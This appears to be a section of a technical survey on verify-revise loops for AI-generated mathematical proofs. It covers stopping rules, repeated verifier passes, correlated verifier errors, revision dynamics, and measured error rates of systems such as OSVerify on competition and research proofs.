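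### Checking the error report

A false objection can lead the prover to change a correct step. Huang and Yang found that their verifier sometimes reported gaps that a mathematician would not count as gaps, so step 4 of their pipeline reviews the report and is meant to remove them. This review could delete a valid objection, but the solution still has to pass later checks. Huang and Yang also tell the prover to consider each remaining objection and, if it disagrees with one, to rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

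Two results from other systems support such a review. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite a proof as a series of blocks and check each block. A final step then decides whether each reported fault is real or only a product of the rewriting. When they made this step treat every reported fault as real, the system did worse than a single model that judged the original proof. The final step normally also regrades every step of the proof and looks for missed errors, so the experiment removed more than the review of reported faults. Rewriting probably also creates false alarms that an ordinary verifier would not raise.

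Liu describes a more direct test with OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes errors and another, the validator, classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. The validator can also review objections from other verifiers. The test used 163 wrong and 37 correct solutions and measured the share of wrong ones a verifier could reject without rejecting any correct one. Adding the validator raised this share from 71.2% to 80.8% for a group of models that debate each solution, and from 0% to 92.6% for the block-by-block method. The collection is small, but these gains suggest that step 4 is worth keeping, even though Huang and Yang treat it as optional.

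### Search and other tools

Huang and Yang turned off web search and code so that the model could not look up the solutions to published Olympiad problems. A research proof, however, may depend on theorems scattered across the literature. Feng and colleagues found that without search, their model often invented references. Internet access alone did not fix this, but training the model to use search greatly reduced made-up titles and authors. The remaining errors were subtler. In one answer, Aletheia cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. Access to Python made little difference, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the model was already good at the calculations involved.

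The verifier needs search as much as the prover, because it cannot recognise an error like the Galambos citation from the proof alone. In Rethlas, the verifier looks up each cited statement, checks that it applies and compares the definitions, since two papers may use the same word differently. Both agents can use Matlas, a search engine for mathematical statements. Its current version covers 8.51 million statements from journals and textbooks, and the agents can search with a statement instead of keywords.

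Rethlas turns search off in odd rounds and on in even ones, so the first attempt relies on the model's own ideas and the second can draw on the literature. Liu describes this as a balance between thinking deeply and learning from published work, but does not measure its effect. In Requena and colleagues' Lean experiments, search tools helped less than error feedback or memory, but those tools were mainly for finding the right entries in Lean's library.

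Rules about sources can also have side effects. Rethlas requires the prover to quote every outside result in full so that the verifier can check it. One proof about algebraic groups needed a result from a copyrighted book. The prover avoided quoting the book and instead cited a theorem from a freely available survey, but that theorem did not include the assertion the proof needed.

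## When should the loop stop?

A verify-revise loop stops when the verifier accepts a draft or the loop reaches its iteration limit. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof, the run ends there, even if the prover would have written a correct one two rounds later. If the limit is too low, the run ends before the prover solves a problem it could have solved with more rounds, and the user still pays for every round used. A stricter condition for acceptance lets fewer wrong proofs through, but more runs reach the limit.

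### A calculation with fresh drafts

Suppose for now that the prover ignores the error reports and writes an entirely new draft each round. Each draft is correct with probability *c*. The verifier has false acceptance rate *f* and false rejection rate *r*. In any round, the loop accepts a correct proof with probability *c*(1 − *r*) and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)*f*. The chance *s* that the round ends the run is the sum of these:

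*s* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*f*.

A run ends in acceptance within *N* rounds with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is *c*(1 − *r*)/*s*, which is the formula from the first section with *c* in place of *p* and *f* in place of *a*. This share does not depend on *N*, because an accepted proof is equally likely to be correct whichever round it comes from. Raising *N* therefore produces more accepted proofs, but the same share of them are wrong.

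For a hard problem with *c* = 0.05, *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, *s* = 0.045 + 0.19 = 0.235. 98% of runs end in acceptance within 15 rounds, after about four rounds on average, but only 0.045/0.235 = 19% of the accepted proofs are correct. Out of 100 runs, 19 end with a correct proof, 79 with a wrong one and 2 with nothing.

### Requiring several passes

Huang and Yang run their verifier five times on a solution and accept it only if it passes every time. If the five checks are independent, a correct draft passes them all with probability 0.9⁵ = 59%, and a wrong one with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.032%. About 99% of the accepted proofs are then correct, but only 36.5% of runs end in acceptance within 15 rounds.

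The stricter rule also finds more correct proofs, 36 per 100 runs instead of 19, because with a single pass most runs stop at a wrong proof before the prover has written a correct one. But it also makes runs longer, with an average of twelve drafts instead of four. The loop can stop checking a draft as soon as it fails once, so the verifier reads each draft 1.4 times on average instead of five. Doubling the limit to 30 rounds would raise the share of runs that end with an accepted proof to 60%, and 99% of the accepted proofs would still be correct.

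The effect of each pass is easier to see in odds. Before the verifier reads a draft, the odds that it is correct are 1 to 19. Each pass multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*)/*f* = 4.5, so five passes multiply them by about 1,845 and bring them to 97 to 1. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) expresses this as every independent check adding the same amount to the log-odds.

The user can also set the number of passes by choosing how much risk to tolerate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for a person checking a language model's claims. Each passed check multiplies a running evidence value by 1/*q*, where *q* is an upper bound on the chance that the check passes a false claim. A failed check ends the review. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/*ε*, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to at most *ε*. With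 *q* = 0.2, three passes bring the value to 125, above the 100 needed for a risk of 1%. The bound covers only one claim, so a loop that tests 15 drafts this way could have a total risk of up to 15%.

The bound *q* must also hold for proofs that have passed the earlier checks, and it fails if the verifier misses the same flaw every time.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose the verifier passes 5% of the wrong proofs every time, and each of the other wrong proofs about 16% of the time. Its overall false acceptance rate is still 20%, so the results with a single pass do not change. But with five passes, only 38% of the accepted proofs are correct.

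| Over 15 rounds | One pass | Five independent passes | Five passes, 5% of wrong proofs always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in acceptance | 98% | 36.5% | 70% |
| Accepted proofs that are correct | 19% | 99% | 38% |
| Correct proofs per 100 runs | 19 | 36 | 27 |
| Wrong proofs per 100 runs | 79 | fewer than 1 | 43 |

In this example, the share of accepted proofs that are correct peaks at 42% with three passes and falls to 27% with ten. Each additional pass rejects a tenth of the remaining correct proofs but none of the proofs with flaws the verifier can't see. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* calls the limit these flaws impose a "blind-spot ceiling" and finds that the best number of checks can be finite even when checks cost nothing.

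Language models tend to make the same mistakes when they judge the same material. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models compared pairs of responses, and even a unanimous verdict provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Neither panel judged proofs, but both consisted of different models, and five readings by one model probably share even more errors.

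One long reading may therefore use computation better than several short ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on step-by-step checking of solutions to hard mathematical problems. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B checked better when it reasoned for longer, but taking the best of up to 16 short readings barely helped.

Requiring a proof to pass many checks can work if the verifier is trained for the task. In the searches that used the most compute, Shao and colleagues stopped after 16 iterations or when a proof had passed all 64 checks. For the competition problems that their model fully solved, the proofs had passed all 64, and for the others the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs. With a false rejection rate of 10%, a correct proof would pass 64 independent checks only about once in 850 attempts. The rule therefore needs a much lower false rejection rate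 or a great many drafts, and this search wrote up to 512 revised proofs in each iteration.

### A test of five passes

Huang and Yang reported that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, and that a few more readings would very likely catch any it missed. They based this on long observation and had not measured the verifier's error rates. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, later ran the same code at Google DeepMind, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 30 hard IMO-style problems. Each run could last up to 30 iterations but stopped early after ten failed checks in a row. They launched up to 100 parallel runs per problem, until at least one returned a solution.

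The loop returned solutions to 28 of the 30 problems, and human experts gave them 24.8% of the available points. At seven points per problem, that is about 52 out of 210, so at most seven solutions can have earned full marks. At least three-quarters of the solutions that had passed five checks in a row were therefore wrong or incomplete. This is far from the 99% calculated for independent readings.

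Repeated errors are one likely cause, and the number of attempts is another. In a hundred runs of up to 30 iterations, the verifier can have thousands of chances to accept a wrong proof. Even if its readings were independent and *f* were 0.2, the loop would accept a wrong proof on roughly half of the problems that the prover cannot solve. A loop that reruns until something passes therefore needs a stricter condition for accepting a proof than a single run does.

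The strength of the model matters too. With a newer version of Gemini, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the same 30 problems, and Feng and colleagues report a score of 96% on those 29. A better prover raises *c* and a better verifier lowers *f*, so a stopping rule that fails with one model may be adequate with a stronger one.

### What revision changes

So far every draft has been new, but in an actual loop the prover revises the draft that the verifier rejected. Let the repair rate *ρ* be the chance that a revision turns a wrong draft into a correct one, and the damage rate *δ* the chance that it turns a correct draft into a wrong one. If *x*ₜ is the share of drafts that are correct after *t* revisions, then

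*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *x*ₜ)*ρ*.

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at *x* = *ρ*/(*ρ* + *δ*). Each revision multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *ρ* − *δ*, so the early revisions bring the largest gains. The quality of the first drafts affects how far the share moves, but not the limit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this chain in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it with eight models on eight sets of questions. They measured the two rates in a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy.

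With the same repair and damage rates, revision can lower a high score or raise a low one. In the 2023 experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse with each round of self-correction. Its three scores fit a repair rate of about 0.32 and a damage rate of about 0.06, which would eventually bring its score down from 95.5% to about 85%. (Three scores are just enough to determine the two rates, so this illustrates the chain but doesn't test it.) At the same rates, a set of answers that started at 50% would have improved. On a hard proof problem very few first drafts are correct, so there is usually much more to repair than to damage.

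A verifier reduces the damage, because the prover revises a correct draft only after a false rejection. In the ideal case that Yang and colleagues consider, no correct answer is lost, and the share of correct answers tends to 100%. A strict acceptance rule weakens this protection. With *r* = 0.1, 10% of correct drafts go back for revision after one reading, but 41% go back after five independent readings if a single rejection is enough.

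Revision can still help a lot under the strict rule. Suppose again that 5% of first drafts are correct, and that revision repairs 10% of rejected wrong drafts and damages 10% of rejected correct ones. With one pass, revision raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 19% to 32%. With five independent passes, it raises the share of runs that end in acceptance within 15 rounds from 36.5% to 74%, and more than 99% of the accepted proofs are correct.

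These figures assume that the rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues justify this by showing the model only its latest answer. Le Duc and Liberti's loop does the same, but Rethlas does not. Yang and colleagues also repeated the question and had the models correct their own answers, mostly on short tasks and without a separate verifier. In a verify-revise loop, the prover revises in response to one verifier's objections, and its drafts may become better at passing that verifier without becoming correct. The false acceptance rate would then rise with each round.

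The verifier may also make the same mistake on every draft of a problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tested for this in GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. One verifier's errors were correlated across the attempts, although differences in problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation. Adding more verifiers to a vote does not address this kind of correlation.

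### How many rounds to allow

Le Duc and Liberti's loop needed 9, 7, 3, 6 and 5 rounds for problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, and they judged all five proofs correct. It did not solve problem 6. A limit of 5 rounds would have produced only two of the proofs, and a limit of 8 would have produced four. Their actual limit was 15, six more than any of these proofs needed, but among the number theory conjectures one acceptance came in the last round.

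The verifiers rejected 25 drafts in these five runs. If all 25 were wrong, a single verifier with *f* = 0.2 would have had a 0.4% chance of rejecting them all. If two such verifiers made independent errors and both had to approve a draft, the chance would have been 36%. So on these problems the false acceptance rate of the pair was probably well below 20%, though some of the rejected drafts may have been correct.

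Le Duc and Liberti measure how hard a problem is for their system by the number of rounds it takes. By this measure, problem 1 was the hardest, though they call it the easiest for humans. One run per problem is not enough to support such a ranking. If every problem had the same one-in-six chance of acceptance in each round, the number of rounds would average 6 with a standard deviation of 5.5, so chance alone could easily produce counts from 3 to 9.

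Shao and colleagues measured the gain from additional rounds on 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 IMO. They ran 32 threads per problem, and each thread stopped when the prover gave its own proof a perfect score or reached the limit on attempts. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as they raised that limit from one to eight. However, they scored the proofs with their own verifier, which they had trained the prover to satisfy, so an outside grader might have seen a smaller gain.

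For research problems, Liu suggests a first attempt with 20 rounds and one to three parallel branches, using a version of Rethlas with a stricter verifier. The user can later resume the run with more rounds. Liu says a run typically takes one to five hours. Rethlas took 44 minutes to prove a result about algebraic groups and almost five hours to find a counterexample in combinatorics. On another combinatorics problem, three runs produced drafts but no accepted proof.

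Starting with a modest limit and extending it later makes sense, but proofs accepted in late rounds should be trusted less than the first calculation implies. That calculation used the same *c* for every problem. If *c* is instead 0.1 for half of the problems and 0 for the other half, which the prover cannot solve, then with one pass, 19% of the proofs accepted in round 1 are correct, but only 9% of those accepted in round 15. By then, most of the remaining runs are on problems the prover cannot solve, where every acceptance is a mistake.

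A failed run, however, is weak evidence that the prover can't solve the problem. With the same mixture of problems and five independent passes, 29% of the runs that reach the 15-round limit are on problems the prover could have solved.

### Revising or starting again at equal cost

A loop can use 15 rounds to revise one draft, to write 15 new drafts, or to do some of each. If a revision takes as much compute as a new draft, revising is better at first whenever the repair rate *ρ* is greater than *c*. But the repair rate falls as a run goes on, because drafts with easily repaired errors leave the loop and drafts with hopeless plans remain.

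Suppose 5% of new drafts are correct, and 30% of the wrong ones are fixable, with each revision having a 40% chance of fixing them. The other wrong drafts follow a plan that cannot work. If the verifier makes no mistakes, writing only new drafts yields 5 correct proofs per 100 rounds, where a round is one draft or one revision. Allowing one revision before starting again raises this to 8.4, and allowing two gives nearly the same. Allowing 14 lowers it to 3, because most rounds go to revising drafts whose plan cannot work.

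Experiments with machine-checked proofs support this. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a test with ten wrong Lean proofs of the same theorem. Each proof was the starting point for five separate runs of up to 32 revisions. Some of the proofs usually needed only a few revisions, and the starting proof mattered more than chance variation between runs. So when a run fails, writing a new draft may work better than starting another run from the old one. The paper's system also keeps a revision only if a model judges it more promising than the best proof so far, which limits the damage from a bad revision.

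*AlgoVeri* (2026) compares revising with restarting at equal computation, on the task of writing programs with machine-checkable proofs of correctness. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, revision chains of up to 15 rounds did not significantly outperform the same number of fresh attempts, and often did worse. The paper suggests that the model may treat an error message as a reason to try again rather than as a guide to repair. Google's Gemini kept improving over 15 rounds of repair, but the equal-computation test did not include it, so fresh attempts might have helped it as much.

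There is contrary evidence from autoformalization, the translation of ordinary statements into formal language. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a revision loop got more translations past a formal prover than ten independent drafts per problem did on three of four problem sets. On the fourth, all the methods were close to the maximum. The formal prover's feedback also mattered, since the Self-Refine method, which lacked it, did significantly worse than Reflexion. Revision may help less when the critic is a language model, which can raise false objections.

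None of these three experiments tested natural-language proofs with a model as verifier, so they cannot settle how many revisions a draft should get. Dividing the rounds between the two strategies is a reasonable hedge. The *Seed Prover Announcement* describes such a division for a system that writes Lean proofs. In its light setting, Seed Prover makes up to eight attempts at a problem and revises each up to eight times, all within an hour.

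## How often does a model verifier err, and what makes it stricter?

Researchers measure a verifier's error rates by giving it proofs that people have already graded. At the extremes, one model passed about 80% of the wrong solutions it checked, and one procedure rejected all ten wrong proofs in a small test. Stricter verifiers also tend to reject more correct proofs, so a low false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate. Some papers use "false negative" for a wrong proof that passes, and others use it for a correct proof that fails.

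### Error rates on competition proofs

*Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct and properly justified.

The researchers tested 29 models as verifiers and published two averages for each. Both combine the share of correct solutions that the model accepts with the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. The ordinary mean *m* is the balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a coin toss. The harmonic mean *h* is low if either share is low. Together they determine the two shares, which are

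*m* ± √(*m*(*m* − *h*)).

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, *m* is 58.9% and *h* is 33.6%, so the two shares are about 98% and 20%. Weak verifiers in this test marked nearly every step as correct, so the 98% must be the share of correct solutions accepted. GPT-4.1 therefore rejected only about 20% of the wrong solutions and accepted the other 80%. GPT-5 did best, with shares of about 94% and 86%. We can't tell from the averages which share is which, so its false acceptance rate was either about 6% or about 14%.

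GPT-5 was worse at locating errors than at detecting them. Its balanced accuracy fell from 89.7% to 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. In a loop, a verifier may therefore correctly reject a proof but point the prover to the wrong step.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six newer models on three collections of Olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the large ones, but the rate at which they accepted incorrect proofs was 13 percentage points higher on average.

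The instructions mattered as much as the model. A prompt for strict step-by-step evaluation brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may overlook how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

They also looked at how wrong proofs get approved. Sometimes the verifier repeats the flawed reasoning almost word for word and accepts it. In other cases it invents the missing argument and doesn't report the gap, which is the risk in letting a verifier act as a solver. Naik and colleagues found a prompt that, instead of forbidding such repairs, asks the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

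The open model gpt-oss-120b found 137 of 140 known errors across twelve prompts combined, but only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. These prompts were too harsh to use alone, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3%. The verifier therefore uses a second set of prompts to vote on each proof, making twelve calls and accepting the proof if at least eight approve it. Voting reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, and raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%.

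### Rejecting a proof on one objection

A pessimistic verifier reads a proof several times and rejects it if any reading finds an error, as in Huang and Yang's five-pass rule. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of rule on its own.

The pessimistic rule can catch errors that most readings miss, which a majority vote would let through. In the experiments, majority voting had almost no effect, while the pessimistic rule's results kept improving with more readings.

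The best version, progressive verification, changes what each reading concentrates on:

1. The model checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, the program divides the proof in half and the model examines each half closely.
3. If both halves pass, the program divides them again, down to a minimum length.

With three levels, a proof gets at most seven checks. An obvious error ends the process early, so most of the computation goes to proofs that are hard to fault.

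In a single ordinary reading of each of 1,000 human-graded Olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini rejected 8.3% of the correct ones and accepted about 34% (by the same kind of calculation as above) of the wrong ones. Progressive verification lowered the false acceptance rate to 18.4% but raised the false rejection rate to 15.0%.

The actual cost may be lower, because some of the rejected "correct" proofs were wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed a sample of false rejections by hand and sorted the objections:

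| Verifier | Critical error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the stronger models, the human grades were often wrong. The weakest model's objections were nearly all baseless, so its strictness did lead it to reject correct proofs. The reviewers also invented the method, but another group found similar grading mistakes in a different collection, Hard2Verify. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked its solutions and concluded that 5 of the 42 labelled correct were wrong.

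One of those five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every interior cut must then run all the way across. A square divided into one rectangle on top and two smaller squares below is a counterexample, because the vertical cut stops halfway up and no point is a corner of all three pieces. The original graders had passed the solution, although the rest of it depended on the false claim.

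### Writing out every step

A verifier can also try to expand each step into a full argument. If it can't, the step is suspect. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that works this way. It splits a proof into deduction steps and marks each one "open". For every step it writes down three things:

- what the step takes from the proof itself, including any assumptions in force at that point;
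- what it takes from the literature, with a proof or a precise citation;
- the routine rules of logic and algebra that it uses.

A step becomes "verified" only when this longer argument is complete. It becomes "flawed" only if the agent can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement, and a second look confirms it. The agent accepts the proof when every step is verified, and rejects it if a flaw is confirmed or if five attempts in a row bring no progress. A wrong proof can therefore fail even when the agent never finds the error, because the false step remains unverified.

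Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians released unpublished problems from their own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs correct and 10 wrong. For a wrong proof, the verifier also had to identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted, of 11 | Wrong proofs rejected, of 10 | Right verdicts, of 21 |
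|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, writing out every step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent and a plain sentence-by-sentence check with no special bookkeeping each classified 18 proofs correctly, compared with 15.33 for the same model reading the whole proof. The agent caught one more wrong proof than the plain check but also rejected one more correct proof. These results support checking proofs in small pieces, but they give little evidence that one way of doing so is better than the other. The conclusions drawn from this comparison are more cautious in the abstract of a retitled conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*.

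The sample is also very small. A verifier that accepts 26% of wrong proofs on average would still reject all ten in a sample of ten about one time in twenty. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told simply to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". He suspects that Gemini's training included public discussion of these proofs, which would make the test too easy. For the other systems, he discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to such material, but the logs don't record what a model saw in training.

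The agent wrongly rejected three proofs because they left conventions unstated. Two of the proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, but the definition allows those entries to be zero. Specialists take for granted that they are positive in this problem. The agent accepted the third proof when Sun gave it the reference solution and the initial conditions.

A prover in a loop could often answer this kind of objection by adding a sentence, but someone sorting finished proofs could lose a correct result because of it. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test of models on lemmas from research papers, a judge that had to approve every step also tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that people would ignore. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut one kind of error on prose proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but the other kind became more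 common and overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

### Proposing errors, then checking them

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tries to avoid this trade-off. Its error proposer can raise many doubtful objections, because the validator examines each one before it can sink the proof. A check runs as follows:

1. The program splits the proof into two parts at a natural boundary and then splits each part again. With the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces to examine.
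2. For each piece, the proposer lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the proof. It can still see the problem and the entire proof.
3. The validator receives one proposed error at a time, along with the problem and the proof. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and it repeats this judgement 16 times.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. If the score reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

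Suppose the proposer finds three possible errors, and they get 15, 6 and 2 "substantial" votes out of 16. The score is 15/16, and the two weaker objections have no effect. A proof with ten weak objections can pass, whereas a pessimistic verifier would reject it for any one of them.

Nie and colleagues argue that correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so a verifier should hardly ever discard one. They therefore limit false rejections and measure the share of wrong proofs each method catches within that limit. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b when a method may reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

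| Method | Putnam100 (58 wrong, 50 correct) | Hard2Verify (163 wrong, 37 correct) | FirstProof-Eval (59 wrong, 35 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting over 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The single judge scored zero on those two collections because it rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, not because it found no errors. It answers only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof, which catches no errors. With a 10% limit, its figure on FirstProof-Eval rises from 0% to 43.3%.

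The pessimistic rule also scores zero on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, because with 16 readings it rejected more than 10% of the correct proofs there. This test used plain repetition, not the progressive version. If no false rejections are allowed, even OSVerify with the untrained validator scores zero on Putnam100.

Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, so these are not the error rates of the best current verifiers. They wanted to imitate research in which the problem is too hard for the model, and newer models might have solved the problems. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the percentages. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-5-mini, although OSVerify's lead over voting on Hard2Verify shrank to less than three percentage points.

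The table also makes the methods with a threshold look better than they are, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for scoring. In a fairer test, they set the thresholds using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. With a 5% target for the share of correct proofs rejected, OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 wrong proofs in Putnam100 and rejected 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting could meet that target only by accepting every proof. With a 10% target, voting caught 17 wrong proofs and OSVerify caught 47.

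The advantage remains, but the false rejection rate is uncertain. Two rejections out of 50 is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. FirstProof-Eval has so few correct proofs that 5% of them is fewer than two.

Going from 16 to 64 judgements didn't close the gap, and the figure for voting on FirstProof-Eval stayed at 35.6% in that test. One explanation is that confirming an error is easier than finding one, a difference Shao and colleagues had already seen. When gpt-oss-120b scored whole proofs in FirstProof-Eval, it rated a random wrong proof worse than a random correct one 68% of the time, but when it scored proposed errors, it rated a real error worse than a false alarm 90% of the time. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had decided which proposed errors were real, so the 90% figure depends partly on that model's judgement.

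OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, about half of them in the validator. Training the validator on 1,687 labelled errors improved the results on two of the three collections. The trained version could also match the untrained one with roughly a quarter of the tokens.

If one in every n accepted proofs is correct, a mathematician must read about n of them to find a correct one. Suppose 5% of the candidates are correct and the verifier rejects 5% of the correct ones. At the rates for FirstProof-Eval, the mathematician would read about 14 proofs per correct one after voting and about 9 after OSVerify. That would reduce the reading, but most of the accepted proofs would still be wrong.

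### Errors in research papers

OSVerify has been run on stronger models to review current research. Nie and colleagues used it to check eleven preprints from OpenAI, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one that OpenAI's own models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived revision. According to Liu, the topics included the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and unit distances in the plane, and OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra.

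The result of eleven out of eleven, though impressive, doesn't give an error rate, because Nie and colleagues do not report how many false objections the experts had to read, and there were no error-free papers for comparison. The papers' main results held up, so a verifier that rejects all eleven is right about the written proofs, but a reader who took the rejections to mean that the theorems were false would be wrong every time. In such cases, the error report is more useful to a verify-revise loop than the verdict.

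The other well-documented case is the number theory draft that passed twelve rounds of AI checks before a verifier on an older model found an error. The draft was a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which says that a certain number attached to an elliptic curve is always 1 or −1. In *On the Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe how they used AI to find and check the proof. Chi ran the twelve checks with Codex on GPT-6 Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5. OSVerify, which Liu then ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the draft wrongly claimed the coefficients of a power series are rational for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rationals. It also suggested repairs for the three places that relied on this claim. A later run on GPT-6 Astra found nothing further.

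If each of the 12 checks had an independent 50% chance of catching the mistake, the chance of all 12 missing it would be about 1 in 4,000, so they probably missed it for a shared reason. The check that caught it used an older model, so greater mathematical ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Still, this was one mistake in one paper, and nobody reports rerunning the 12 checks with other instructions. The published accounts also disagree about which models took part.

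The main results survived in these two cases, but Liu describes another in which the errors were fatal to the proof. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer about two bases in representation theory, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

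All of these reports come from people with a stake in the tool. Liu helped write the OSVerify paper, the Manin constant paper and the notes that describe the Kamnitzer case. The experts who confirmed the errors provide some outside support, but no independent group appears to have published an evaluation of OSVerify. The reports also give no figure for how often OSVerify missed errors in the papers it reviewed.

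*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests block-by-block proof checking more systematically, on mathematics research papers containing errors that their authors later corrected. The verifier had to report where the errors were. Block-by-block checking found more of them, with fewer false alarms, than checking the proofs without rewriting them first. The measured false alarm rate is an upper limit, because a genuine error that no author has corrected counts as a false alarm.

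### Does difficulty explain the gap?

Despite these figures, Huang and Yang could reasonably say that their verifier seldom missed critical errors. *Hard2Verify* tested the model they used, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though with different instructions. The model's two averages imply that it misjudged about 10% of one class of solutions (correct or wrong) and 19% of the other, so it passed between a tenth and a fifth of the wrong solutions in a single reading. The labels also count unjustified steps as errors, while Huang and Yang's remark concerns only critical ones.

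Even if a verifier's error rates stay the same, the proofs it accepts are also less likely to be correct on harder problems, because fewer of the drafts are correct. If it accepts 10% of incorrect drafts and rejects 19% of correct ones, 89% of accepted proofs are correct when half of the drafts are, but only 14% when 2% of the drafts are. This probably explains much of why Huang and Yang's code did so badly in the test by Luong and colleagues.

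Error rates probably also rise with difficulty. With GPT-5-mini and the 5% limit, voting caught 82.9% of the wrong solutions in Hard2Verify but only 42.6% in FirstProof-Eval, which consists of research problems. OSVerify caught 85.7% and 60.0%, respectively. In Sun's experiment, the wrong proofs that passed the whole-proof checks relied on mathematics where the model's knowledge was weak.

Putnam100 complicates this explanation because voting with GPT-5-mini caught only 58.1% of its wrong proofs, even though its problems come from undergraduate competitions. This may be because its correct proofs are official solutions, which tend to be concise. A verifier that objects to omitted details would reject some of them, so the threshold would have to be more lenient to keep such rejections within the 5% limit. The proofs in FirstProof-Eval also differ from the others in more than difficulty, since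 they are much longer than those in Putnam100 and come from both people and AI systems.

None of these tests varied the difficulty while keeping the length and style of the proofs the same, so they don't show how much of the drop is due to difficulty alone. Either way, when a loop is run on a research problem, more wrong proofs are likely to pass than the competition figures suggest.

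## How much does the loop add on competition problems?

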